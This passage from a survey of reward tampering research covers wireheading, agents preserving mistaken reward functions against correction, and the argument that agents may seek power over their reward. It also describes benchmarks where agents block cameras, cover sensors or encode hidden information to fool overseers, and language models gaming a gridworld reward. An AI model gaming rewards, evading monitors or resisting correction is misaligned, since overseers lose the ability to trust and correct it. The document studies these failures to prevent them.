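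Riggable learning can also make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career the child ends up wanting. The child still asks her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the reward of 1 from asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to such a sacrifice after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions, and that an unriggable process never does.

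They tested this on a grid of twelve squares, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. They trained the agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and repeated every training run 1,000 times. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches. Until then, it gives the possible answers equal weight. A second, "counterfactual" agent takes as its goal whatever the mother would say if the agent followed a fixed default policy of walking straight to her.

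| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own values | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids both parents and goes straight for the money. The gap in the third case is less informative, because it comes from the experimenters' decision to count the mother as right. If they had chosen the father, the standard agent would have scored 5.2.

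The counterfactual method works for any learning rule. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own function there. If its goal is instead the function that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing. But designers have to define that hypothetical situation in terms of the agent's model. If the agent is meant to learn its goal by asking a parent, they also have to define what counts as a parent and as asking. Armstrong and colleagues also expect almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable. Designers who want to correct their mistakes later may therefore have to accept some risk of manipulation.

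### Value reinforcement learning

The designs so far leave open what a reward should count as evidence of once the agent can alter it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, separate the reward a person intends from the one that arrives. The person has a true utility function $u^*$, sees the state $s$, and gives an inner reward $\check r=u^*(s)$. The agent receives

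$$r=d_s(\check r)$$

where $d_s$, the self-delusion function, does the same job as the earlier $f_d$ and leaves the reward unchanged while the sensors work.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ predicts which state an action will lead to and which reward will arrive there. $C$ is a distribution over utility functions, which the agent updates as if the reward it receives were the inner reward. The value of an action is

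$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

On its own, this agent is no better than an ordinary reward maximiser. After it receives reward $r$ in state $s$, the only utility functions left are those with $u(s)=r$. Their average value at $s$ is therefore $r$, so $V(a)$ is the expected reward.

In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent can choose between a neutral state and losing. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function $u_1$ that gives a loss −1, and probability 1/3 to a utility function $u_2$ that gives a loss +1. Both give the neutral state 0. The agent's best plan is to lose and set its sensor to 1. That reading would rule out $u_1$ and leave the agent certain that its goal was to lose, so it values the plan at 1.

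Everitt and Hutter's remedy limits the actions the agent may consider. An action qualifies only if, in every state it could lead to, both sets of beliefs give each reward the same probability:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

Losing with a rigged sensor fails this test because a reward of 1 has probability 1 under $B$ but only 1/3 under $C$. The designers don't need to list the ways of rigging a sensor or find the variable in the agent's model that records whether the sensor works.

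For the actions that remain, substituting $C(r\mid s)$ for $B(r\mid s)$ in the average over rewards gives

$$\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u)$$

The agent therefore doesn't expect any permitted action to shift its beliefs about the goal, and $V(a)$ reduces to $\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$, which doesn't contain the received reward. In the chess example, losing is now worth $-2/3+1/3=-1/3$, so the agent chooses the neutral state. It can still learn, because the reward it actually receives changes its beliefs.

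The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent takes one action and receives one reward.
- The two sets of beliefs agree in every state where the sensors work.
- At least one action passes the test.
- The sensors work unless the agent deliberately interferes with them.

The third assumption is strong, because if every action carries even a tiny chance of a sensor fault that makes the beliefs disagree, no action will pass the test. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether agreement on average over states, or approximate agreement, would be enough. The test also misses some faults. Both utility functions assign 0 to the neutral state, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes in that state. Everitt and Hutter accept that the agent might delude itself by accident, or that someone else might tamper with it. They claim only that the agent has no incentive to delude itself.

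A small simulation had 20 states, combining five conditions of the world with four of the sensor. An agent that maximised reward always chose a sensor that reported the highest reward, 3. The constrained agent first worked out its prior over ten utility functions from two states in which the designers knew the sensor was sound. Under most settings, it could then take only actions that left the sensor alone. Both agents had a model of the sensor from the start, so the simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't show that a learned model would be accurate enough.

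### When some rewards are simply wrong

A robot can corrupt its reward signal by accident, for example by stepping into a shower and short-circuiting its reward sensor. In their 2017 paper on corrupted reward, Everitt and colleagues drop the assumption that such accidents don't happen. They measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

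Without some limit on corruption, no agent can do well in every possible world. For any world in which each state $s$ has true reward $\dot R(s)$, there is another in which it has true reward $1-\dot R(s)$ but corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and if its true reward averages 0.8 per step in one, it averages 0.2 in the other. Any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

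An agent that treats reward as evidence can do badly even when few states are corrupt. Suppose it can reach any state and stay there, most states have fairly high rewards, and at most two are corrupt. After visiting every state, it settles on the one it considers best. But there may be another world with the same observed rewards, in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. With 100 states that could be corrupt, the worst-case loss is 0.99 per step, the same as for an agent that maximises the reward it receives. This is the worst case over all the worlds the agent considers, so an agent with good prior information about which states are corrupt could still do well.

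One solution is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is somewhere else. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns about the shower's reward only in the shower, where its sensor is broken. In the kitchen, it could ask someone whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. If at most $q$ places give corrupt reports, the agent can learn a state's true reward from a report made in a place known to be safe, or by taking a majority vote of reports from more than $2q$ places. With $q=2$, the vote needs five places, so that at least three of the reports are correct.

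The 2017 paper suggests using stories about human behaviour, which an agent could hear almost anywhere, or careful human evaluations made in the laboratory. Both rely on the assumption that corruption depends on where the agent is. If people are mistaken about showers, the reports will be wrong in every room and the vote won't reveal the error.

### Choosing at random among good states

The other solution, quantilisation, needs no extra information. The agent finds every state with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and picks one of them at random. If high rewards are common and corrupt states are rare, it will probably pick a good one. With at most $q$ corrupt states out of $|S|$ and the best choice of $\delta$, its average regret is at most

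$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

The bound is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt and 0.19 if one in a hundred is. It assumes that the agent can stay in any state. Everitt and colleagues also give a more general bound for other environments, but it is often much weaker.

They tested the idea on a grid with one corrupt tile, whose observed reward was 1 and true reward was 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and every empty tile had a reward of 0.1. The figures below are average true rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs.

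| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning (chooses better-looking actions more often) | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning had an average observed reward of about 0.92 but spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser did much better, though its results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 0.45. With four goal tiles, it came close to the 0.72 average that an agent would get by choosing evenly among those tiles and the corrupt one. With a single goal tile, choosing evenly would average 0.45, and all three versions fell short of that. As the last row shows, randomising helps little if the agent has few ways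 to get a high reward without corruption.

### The message and what it refers to

Even if the reward channel always works, the agent could conclude that its designers want the reward itself. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, described the incentive this creates as dangerous, because an agent might seek arbitrary power to intervene in its own reward. The 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues traces this incentive to an ambiguity in the data from which an agent learns its goal.

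In one example, a magic box shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent might think that reward depends on the number on the box, or that it depends on the number the camera reads. Both ideas fit all the data as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

The agent could hold up a card with a 1 on it to the camera while the box shows 0.3. If it receives a reward of 1, then reward does not always equal the number on the box. No experiment can refute the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera sees, because it always does. But the reward gives the agent no evidence about whether the designers care about what the camera sees, or care about the box and regard the card as cheating.

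Cohen and colleagues argue from this ambiguity to tampering on four assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, including when it decides whether an experiment is worth its cost.
- It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the goal its designers intended.
- An experiment to tell the two ideas apart costs little.

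The claim that such an agent would endanger people needs further argument. In a Startup Daily article, Cohen and his co-author argue, much as Dewey did, that the agent would keep seeking resources, in this case energy, to protect its reward. They also assume that an agent could gain that much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in direct competition. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* quotes Cohen asking whether researchers could design advanced agents that avoid the paper's assumptions.

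Critics have objected that an agent can predict what would produce reward without wanting it. A monk, for example, may realise that a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuse it because it would change what he cares about. On this view, experience teaches an agent how to achieve its goals but doesn't change those goals. One reply is that an agent is still pursuing reward, whatever its deeper reason, if it keeps revising its idea of success to match the reward it observes and then pursues success. This reply works for value learners, which are built to revise their goals this way, but it doesn't establish that a trained neural network would keep doing so.

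### Five possible remedies

Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to avoid the problem and have concerns about each. The magic box and the earlier results help show where each could fail.

A myopic agent plans only a short way ahead. This discourages takeovers that take many steps, as it did with the delusion box, but it also rules out legitimate projects of the same length. The agent would still hold up the card, because that takes only one step.

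An agent trained by imitation copies what people do instead of searching for whatever scores highest. People rarely cover cameras with cards, so a faithful copy wouldn't either. But it would be no better than people at the task, so designers who want better performance need a way to go beyond the examples. If the agent does this by inferring what the people were trying to achieve, it is again learning a goal from evidence.

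Quantilisation works only if tampering is rare among the high-scoring options. Even then, the risk adds up over repeated choices, and a single successful takeover could be enough for it to fail. An agent with a 0.1% chance of tampering on each choice has about a 63% chance of tampering at least once in 1,000 independent choices.

A risk-averse agent could judge each plan by the worst result that any plausible hypothesis predicts. If honest work is worth 0.9 whether the box or the camera matters, while the card is worth 1 if the camera matters and 0 if the box does, the agent compares worst cases of 0.9 and 0 and works honestly. This protection lasts only while the agent finds it plausible that the box matters. The same caution could also stop it from trying useful plans, because unfamiliar plans often look terrible under some hypothesis.

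Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their actions. An agent that sees someone press the reward button whenever an apricot is on the plate still has to work out whether the pressing is a means or an end. The agent may also misperceive the person's actions. In an example from the 2017 paper, whenever the agent is in one particular state, it sees the person choose the action that someone who wants to be there would choose. Either the person does want that state, or the agent misperceives their actions whenever it is there. The example is built so that both hypotheses predict the same observations. An agent that considers misperception less likely stays in that state permanently, even if the person wanted the other state. Everitt and colleagues note that the example is more contrived than the equivalent for ordinary reinforcement learning, so agents that use inverse reinforcement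 learning may be less vulnerable.

### Whether a better prior is enough

A sensible prior that senses usually work led the agent with faulty perception to the wrong answer. Designers might instead give the agent a strong prior in favour of the goal they intended, which would break the third assumption in Cohen and colleagues' argument. Whether this works depends on what the agent's hypotheses are about.

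Suppose first that the box and camera hypotheses are rival predictions of the reward, and that the agent pursues whatever best predicts it. The agent starts with odds of a million to one that reward follows the box. When it holds up the card, the chance of receiving a reward of 1 is 1% under the box hypothesis and 100% under the camera hypothesis. Each successful test therefore divides the odds by 100. After three tests the odds are even, and after a fourth they are 100 to 1 in favour of the camera.

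Whether the tests are worthwhile to the agent depends on how far ahead it plans. If honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent loses at most 2 by running four tests. In return, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 0.5 per step for the rest of its life. The expected gain exceeds the loss once the agent plans more than four million steps ahead, so a strong prior only postpones the problem for this kind of agent.

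Now suppose that the hypotheses are about what the designers value, and that both include a correct model of the camera. Both predict that the card will produce a reward of 1, so no test changes their odds. Let $p$ be the prior probability that the designers care about the box. With the same values as for the risk-averse agent, honest work is worth 0.9 and the card is worth $1-p$ on average, so even a weak prior ($p>0.1$) is enough for the agent to work honestly.

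That threshold depends on the scale of the two utility functions. If the camera hypothesis allowed values of up to 1,000 for a well-protected signal, the agent would work honestly only if $p$ were above 0.9991. An agent that could satisfy both goals at once might keep the world in good condition and take control of the camera.

A prior can therefore avoid Cohen and colleagues' conclusion, but only if the agent distinguishes the value of the world from the reward it receives as evidence of that value. Everitt and Hutter considered building in this distinction by specifying how the received reward depends on the inner reward in every state. The agent could then maximise its estimate of the inner reward, which they thought would probably solve the wireheading problem. They feared that this specification would be too hard to write in most settings, because designers would have to recognise a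 tampered sensor in a model they may not be able to interpret.

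## Which designs have an incentive to tamper (from 2017)

An agent that separates the value of the world from the reward it receives may still gain by rewriting the program that computes its reward, or by influencing the people who correct that program. Designers who check for such possibilities one at a time can easily miss one. In their 2019 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues checked more systematically, by drawing each design as a causal influence diagram and looking for paths by which tampering could raise the agent's score.

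### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a network of arrows without loops, connecting three kinds of node:

- Decision nodes, drawn as squares, are the agent's actions.
- Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, are the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises.
- Chance nodes, drawn as circles, are everything else.

A solid arrow means one node can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it chooses.

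An agent can have an incentive to control something, $X$, only if $X$ lies on a path along the arrows from a decision $D$ to a utility node $U$:

$$D\to\dots\to X\to\dots\to U$$

If there is no such path, the agent has no incentive to change $X$, because either it cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect its utility. A path doesn't prove that the agent has an incentive, because the diagram leaves out the probabilities. For example, if a reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, there is a path through that function but the agent gains nothing by changing it.

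In the apricot case, let $A_1$ be the agent's action, $x$ what is on the plate, and $d$ the condition of everything between the plate and the reward $r$, including the person's eyes, the button and the wiring. If the reward is the utility node, two paths lead to it:

$$A_1\to x\to r\qquad\qquad A_1\to d\to r$$

Placing an apricot works through the first path, while fooling the person or taking over the button works through the second. Now make $x$ the utility node instead. The condition of the camera still affects the agent's next image $o$, but the image can affect the plate only through what the agent does next:

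$$A_1\to d\to o\to A_2\to x$$

When every path from a node to utility passes through the agent's later actions, the only reason to influence that node is to get better information. The agent might therefore clean the lens but has no reason to cover it. Drawing the diagram this way assumes that the designers managed to make the agent's utility depend on the plate.

### Rocks and diamonds

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) follows Everitt and colleagues in distinguishing three kinds of reward tampering. An agent can rewrite the reward function's code (wireheading in a narrow sense), influence the people whose feedback trains the function (feedback tampering), or feed the function false information (input tampering).

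Everitt and colleagues analyse the first two together because both change which reward function the agent ends up with. They write the reward at step $t$ as $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta_t$ is the function in force at that step. $\Theta_t$ may differ from $\Theta_*$, the function the designers intended.

Their example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings determine whether each rock and each diamond there earns +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks. If the agent passes over the tile where a user stands, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also change them itself by stepping on two other tiles.

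| Design | Best behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives | sets both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects both |
| Judges plans by its current function and foresees changes to it | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges plans by its current function and ignores changes to it | passes the user and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's corrections as evidence of the intended function | visits the user as soon as possible and collects diamonds |
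| Uses the function that a fixed safe policy would have led to | predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

### Judging plans by the current function

An ordinary reward maximiser gains by changing $\Theta_t$ because an arrow leads from each later function to the reward at that step. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that an agent should score every imagined future with the function it has now. At step $k$, it maximises

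$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

This removes the arrow from later functions to the rewards the agent counts. But a longer path remains:

$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$$

The function in force at step 2 determines what the agent does then. An agent that foresees this has a reason to preserve its current function, as the realistic chess agent did. In the grid, the current function contains a mistake, so the agent has a reason to preserve that mistake.

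Designers can also remove the arrow $\Theta_2\to A_2$ from the agent's planning, which makes the agent like the ignorant chess agent. Here the agent's ignorance makes it correctable, because it has no reason to interfere with its reward function or to stop others from changing that function.

A drawback of indifference to correction is that the agent neither protects its function from accidents nor seeks correction. In the grid, it meets the user only because the user is on its direct route. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would miss the correction and deliver rocks. It also can't prepare for a correction, so it might spend a long time moving rocks into the goal area and then have to move them out again.

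Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the learning algorithm can determine which kind of agent designers get. Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some versions of SARSA, a similar algorithm, may take them into account. Designers could therefore unintentionally build an agent that resists correction.

The diagrams also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read the function. An agent might then change its function to convince them that it will cooperate. For an agent that foresees changes, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter it just to see how the user reacts.

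### Feedback the agent cannot influence

Another approach removes the arrow from feedback to reward. The agent's utility then depends on the state and on the intended function $\Theta_*$, a latent variable that the agent cannot change. Feedback is still evidence about $\Theta_*$, but it affects utility only through the agent's later actions, so the agent has an incentive to seek accurate rather than flattering feedback.

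An agent that wants accurate feedback can still cause harm. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about their preferences. As with other value learners, designers also have to specify how feedback relates to the goal. If they wrongly specify that users correct a good goal as often as a bad one, a correction doesn't change the agent's beliefs or behavior.

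The counterfactual method, in which the agent in the earlier example adopted whatever a parent would have said under a default policy, avoids some of this difficulty. If the agent can learn how the user updates the reward function, it can predict what the function would have become under a safe policy, which in the grid is to go to the user and stay there. The diagram has no arrows from the agent's actual behaviour to this hypothetical function, so the agent can't influence it.

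But the agent may then ignore a real correction that the safe policy would not have led to. Suppose a user notices a mistake in the reward function only after seeing the agent knock over a vase. Under the safe policy, the vase would have stayed upright and the user would not have noticed the mistake, so the agent has no reason to adopt the correction. This is a serious weakness because people often find out what they forgot to specify by watching something go wrong.

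Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent would learn its goal from feedback it can't influence but ignore possible changes to the learning process when it plans. If learning went wrong, the user could replace that process with one that always returns the current function, and the agent would have no incentive to prevent this.

### Rewards computed from beliefs

None of this stops an agent from faking the input to its reward function. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile, like a picture taped to part of the lens. The reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The best plan for an ordinary reward maximiser is to fill its view with fake diamonds and then look at the goal area.

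Covering the camera it shares with the reward function would also blind the agent, which discourages it somewhat from tampering. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could cover that one and still see where it was going. Giving the reward function its own sensor therefore strengthens the incentive to tamper, even though it may look like a sensible precaution.

Everitt and colleagues use Hibbard's remedy, which is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the state instead of from the image. This removes the direct arrow from observation to reward, but the combined diagram in their appendix still has a path from the action through the camera's condition, the image and the belief to the reward. The diagram alone therefore doesn't rule out input tampering. The remedy also depends on the agent taking the fake diamonds into account when it updates its beliefs, as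 the apricot agent did when it held up the picture.

The reward function also has to read those beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as $(0.9, 0.1)$, while a retrained model represents it as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward function written for the first model would then reward the opposite of what it did before. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent updates to its world model, even updates that would make it more accurate. An agent that ignores future changes to the model has no such incentive, but someone still has to adjust the reward function after each update.

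### The bucket in the tomato garden

Researchers began testing for tampering before they drew these diagrams. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small grid environments with two scores. The agent observes a reward, but not the performance function, which measures what the designers want.

In one environment, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, and its reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. This is input tampering under the later definition.

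Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the set of environments. Where the observed reward and the hidden measure differed, both algorithms learned to get high reward but did poorly on the hidden measure. The researchers expected this, because neither algorithm had a way to handle the difference. The result confirms that reward maximisers will cheat if an easy way to do so is available.

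Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grids into text for language models. They gave each model the grid, its own symbol and the available actions, but no description of the goal or the reward, and ran 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. These are the average scores in the tomato garden:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
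| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The higher a model's observed reward, the lower its hidden performance. Only the model whose observed and hidden scores matched seems to have avoided the bucket, and it had the best hidden performance. All four scored well below the estimated maximum of about 15, but that estimate comes from the original environments, where episodes could last twice as long.

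It's hard to say what the models were trying to do. In another grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score for not resisting interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. A model that steps under a bucket could be equally confused. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on reward and found that this could widen the gap between the scores, but the four environments they trained on didn't include the tomato garden.

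### Feedback stored in blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) simulates a physical world in which the feedback itself is made of objects. The program that evaluates the agent records each feedback value as the distance between two blocks. If the agent knocks one block, it corrupts the feedback for the next step, while knocking the other corrupts all later feedback.

The agent can also move a block without touching it, by pushing another object into it. Kumar and colleagues still considered the agent's options limited compared with those in the real world. The blocks are also less relevant to the agent's task than a human supervisor would be, which makes tampering less likely. Kumar and colleagues proposed REALab as a minimum test because avoiding tampering there should be no harder than avoiding it in reality.

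*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), proposes a way to learn from feedback that an agent can corrupt. The agent takes one action but gets feedback on another, which it draws separately. The feedback is approval, a judgement of how good the second action would be in the current situation.

Suppose an agent either does its task, which deserves an approval of 1, or pushes the block, which deserves 0. Pushing the block adds 5 to whatever feedback arrives, and the agent currently does each half the time. (These numbers are invented.)

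| Feedback is about | Average for doing the task | Average for pushing the block |
|---|---|---|
| the action the agent just took | 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| a separately drawn action | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |

With ordinary feedback, the agent learns to push the block. With decoupled feedback, corruption raises both averages equally, so the agent still learns that the task is better. More generally, let $a$ be the action taken, $b$ the separately drawn action, $q(b)$ the approval it deserves and $c(a)$ the distortion. Then

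$$\mathbb{E}[q(b)+c(a)\mid b]=q(b)+\mathbb{E}[c(a)]$$

The last term is the same for every $b$, so it can't change which action looks best. The agent can still corrupt the feedback, but training doesn't give it credit for doing so.

This works only if the distortion doesn't depend on which action the feedback is about. If the agent persuades a supervisor that pushing blocks is admirable, feedback rises for pushing but not for the task. Permanent corruption can also destroy the information in the feedback. If the register is stuck at its maximum, every action looks equally good. The supervisor also judges actions the agent didn't take, so they have to predict the consequences.

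### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also used an overseer's judgement, but to address tampering that takes several steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent chooses an action partly for the rewards that will follow later. A MONA agent considers only the immediate reward $r^I$ and the overseer's approval $r^A$, a forecast of how useful the action will be:

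$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\,\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big]$$

In the diagram, this removes every path from the current action to later rewards. A path to the current approval remains, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now.

They tested this in a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole undetected. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Extra steps can therefore subtract at most 0.5, so pushing in a second box always increases the total reward.

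Farquhar and colleagues simulated an overseer by calculating the value of each position for a policy that always does the task as intended. Suppose that policy needs five steps to deliver one box. After a step in the right direction, it needs four more, and the new position has a value of 0.96. If the agent instead starts moving a box towards the camera, the policy might need six more steps, which gives a value of 0.94. A MONA agent takes the first option, even if it could predict that blocking the camera would eventually earn nearly 2.

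Agents that planned only one step ahead didn't block the camera, while agents with the same approvals but a longer horizon did. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for agents with neural networks:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
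| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also reversed the behaviour in agents that started out blocking the camera every time, so it can undo tampering as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

When the overseer's forecasts were noisy, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task. Farquhar and colleagues could still find a planning horizon that was long enough for the task and too short for the trick, but only because they knew how many steps the trick took. They accept that designers wouldn't normally know this and would have to guess conservatively.

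MONA's benefits also depend on the overseer not using the actual results. In another experiment, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and decided on the loan from its summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward the model could earn honestly was $0.7-0.3=0.4$. Under ordinary training, the model learned to exceed this average by encoding nationality in the summary's tone, and MONA prevented this.

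The trick returned when a fixed copy of the model made the decision and the score of the result served as the approval. The model then learned to write summaries that influenced the copy. A designer might well choose this kind of approval, because real outcomes seem more objective than an overseer's opinion.

Relying on an overseer's foresight can also make an agent less capable. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects how well an expert could expect to do after each action, MONA does at least as well as that expert, so it can improve on imitation. But it would probably not find a move as surprising as one that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. Like other kinds of myopia, MONA can't prevent tampering that takes only one step.

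### Replacing the perfect overseer

The overseer in the camera experiment had exact information about what the designers wanted. Heath tried replacing it with one learned from examples. One classifier predicted whether behaviour would lead to the intended result, another predicted whether it would lead to the camera trick, and the difference between their predictions served as approval. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

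This is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe. Heath trained these agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Agents that have barely learned to push one box into a hole have had little chance to learn a longer plan that involves two. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little optimisation and describes the runs as pilots.

Another difficulty is that the classifier for the camera trick needs examples of the trick. An overseer that learns from labelled cases of tampering can learn to recognise only the kinds that someone has already noticed, whereas MONA was meant to work even when overseers can't recognise undesirable behaviour.

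### Tricks the designers knew about

These tests are limited because their designers built in the way to cheat, as *AIXIjs* did with its reward tile, and wrote the hidden scores to count it as failure. Leike and colleagues note that each of their performance functions is specific to its environment and may not apply to other cases of the same problem. Outside a test, nobody has a hidden score that can reveal a way of cheating they haven't thought of.

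Failure in these environments is therefore more informative than success. Leike and colleagues argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple setting is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. Leaving the bucket alone shows only that an algorithm avoided one known way to cheat.

The reinforcement learning agents in the grids also had no general understanding of their own training. They found the bucket or the blind spot by trial and error or, in some of the camera experiments, by calculating from a complete set of rules for the grid. None of them had to work out that its reward came from a computer it might be able to reach, which is the kind of reasoning that worried Dewey, as well as Ring and Orseau.

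A diagram shows only what an agent would gain by tampering if it maximised the objective its designers wrote down, so it can't establish whether a trained model will tamper. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create, and that a model could still tamper for reasons its training didn't directly encourage.

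## Reading facts about the world out of a trained network (from 2021)

Computing an agent's reward from its beliefs, as Everitt and colleagues proposed, requires someone to find those beliefs. That is easy in a grid whose programmers named every variable, but a neural network's world model has no labeled variables. The network turns a camera image into successive lists of numbers, called activations, and training adjusts how it does this until its predictions are accurate. Some combination of activations may track whether an apricot is on the plate, but nothing in the network marks which combination that is. In practice, the pointers problem then becomes the problem of training a second system to read the first.

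### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building that guards a diamond. The building has a camera and a lot of machinery for stopping thieves. A network called the predictor takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos people would like.

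Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might put a picture in front of the camera while a thief takes the diamond. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its activations $z$. The aim is to extract this information, which Christiano and colleagues call latent knowledge.

Their starting point is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads $z$ and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Trainers can label only situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened. Two very different reporters fit those labels perfectly:

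- The direct translator finds whatever in $z$ represents the diamond's location and translates it into human terms. Call its answer $T(z)$.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video $v$ and the actions $a$. Call its answer $H(v,a)$.

On every training example $T(z)=H(v,a)$, so the two have the same error and training has no reason to prefer either. They differ only in the last of these cases:

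| What happens | Can people label it? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lock holds | yes | "there" | "there" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | yes | "gone" | "gone" |
| A thief puts up a screen that visibly rips | yes | "gone" | "gone" |
| A thief puts up a perfect screen | no | "gone" | "there" |

As with Demski's bridge classifier, any mistakes in the labels favour the unintended reading, which here is the human simulator.

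### Better labels and a penalty for reading late

One strategy is to get labels for cases that would fool an observer. A trusted operator runs the building, tries to tamper with the camera, and then records what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer then gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

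The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter matches every label the operator can produce, but it still fails when the system exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. Christiano and colleagues considered using AI assistants to teach people such facts, but discovering them by training a network may take much less computation than explaining them.

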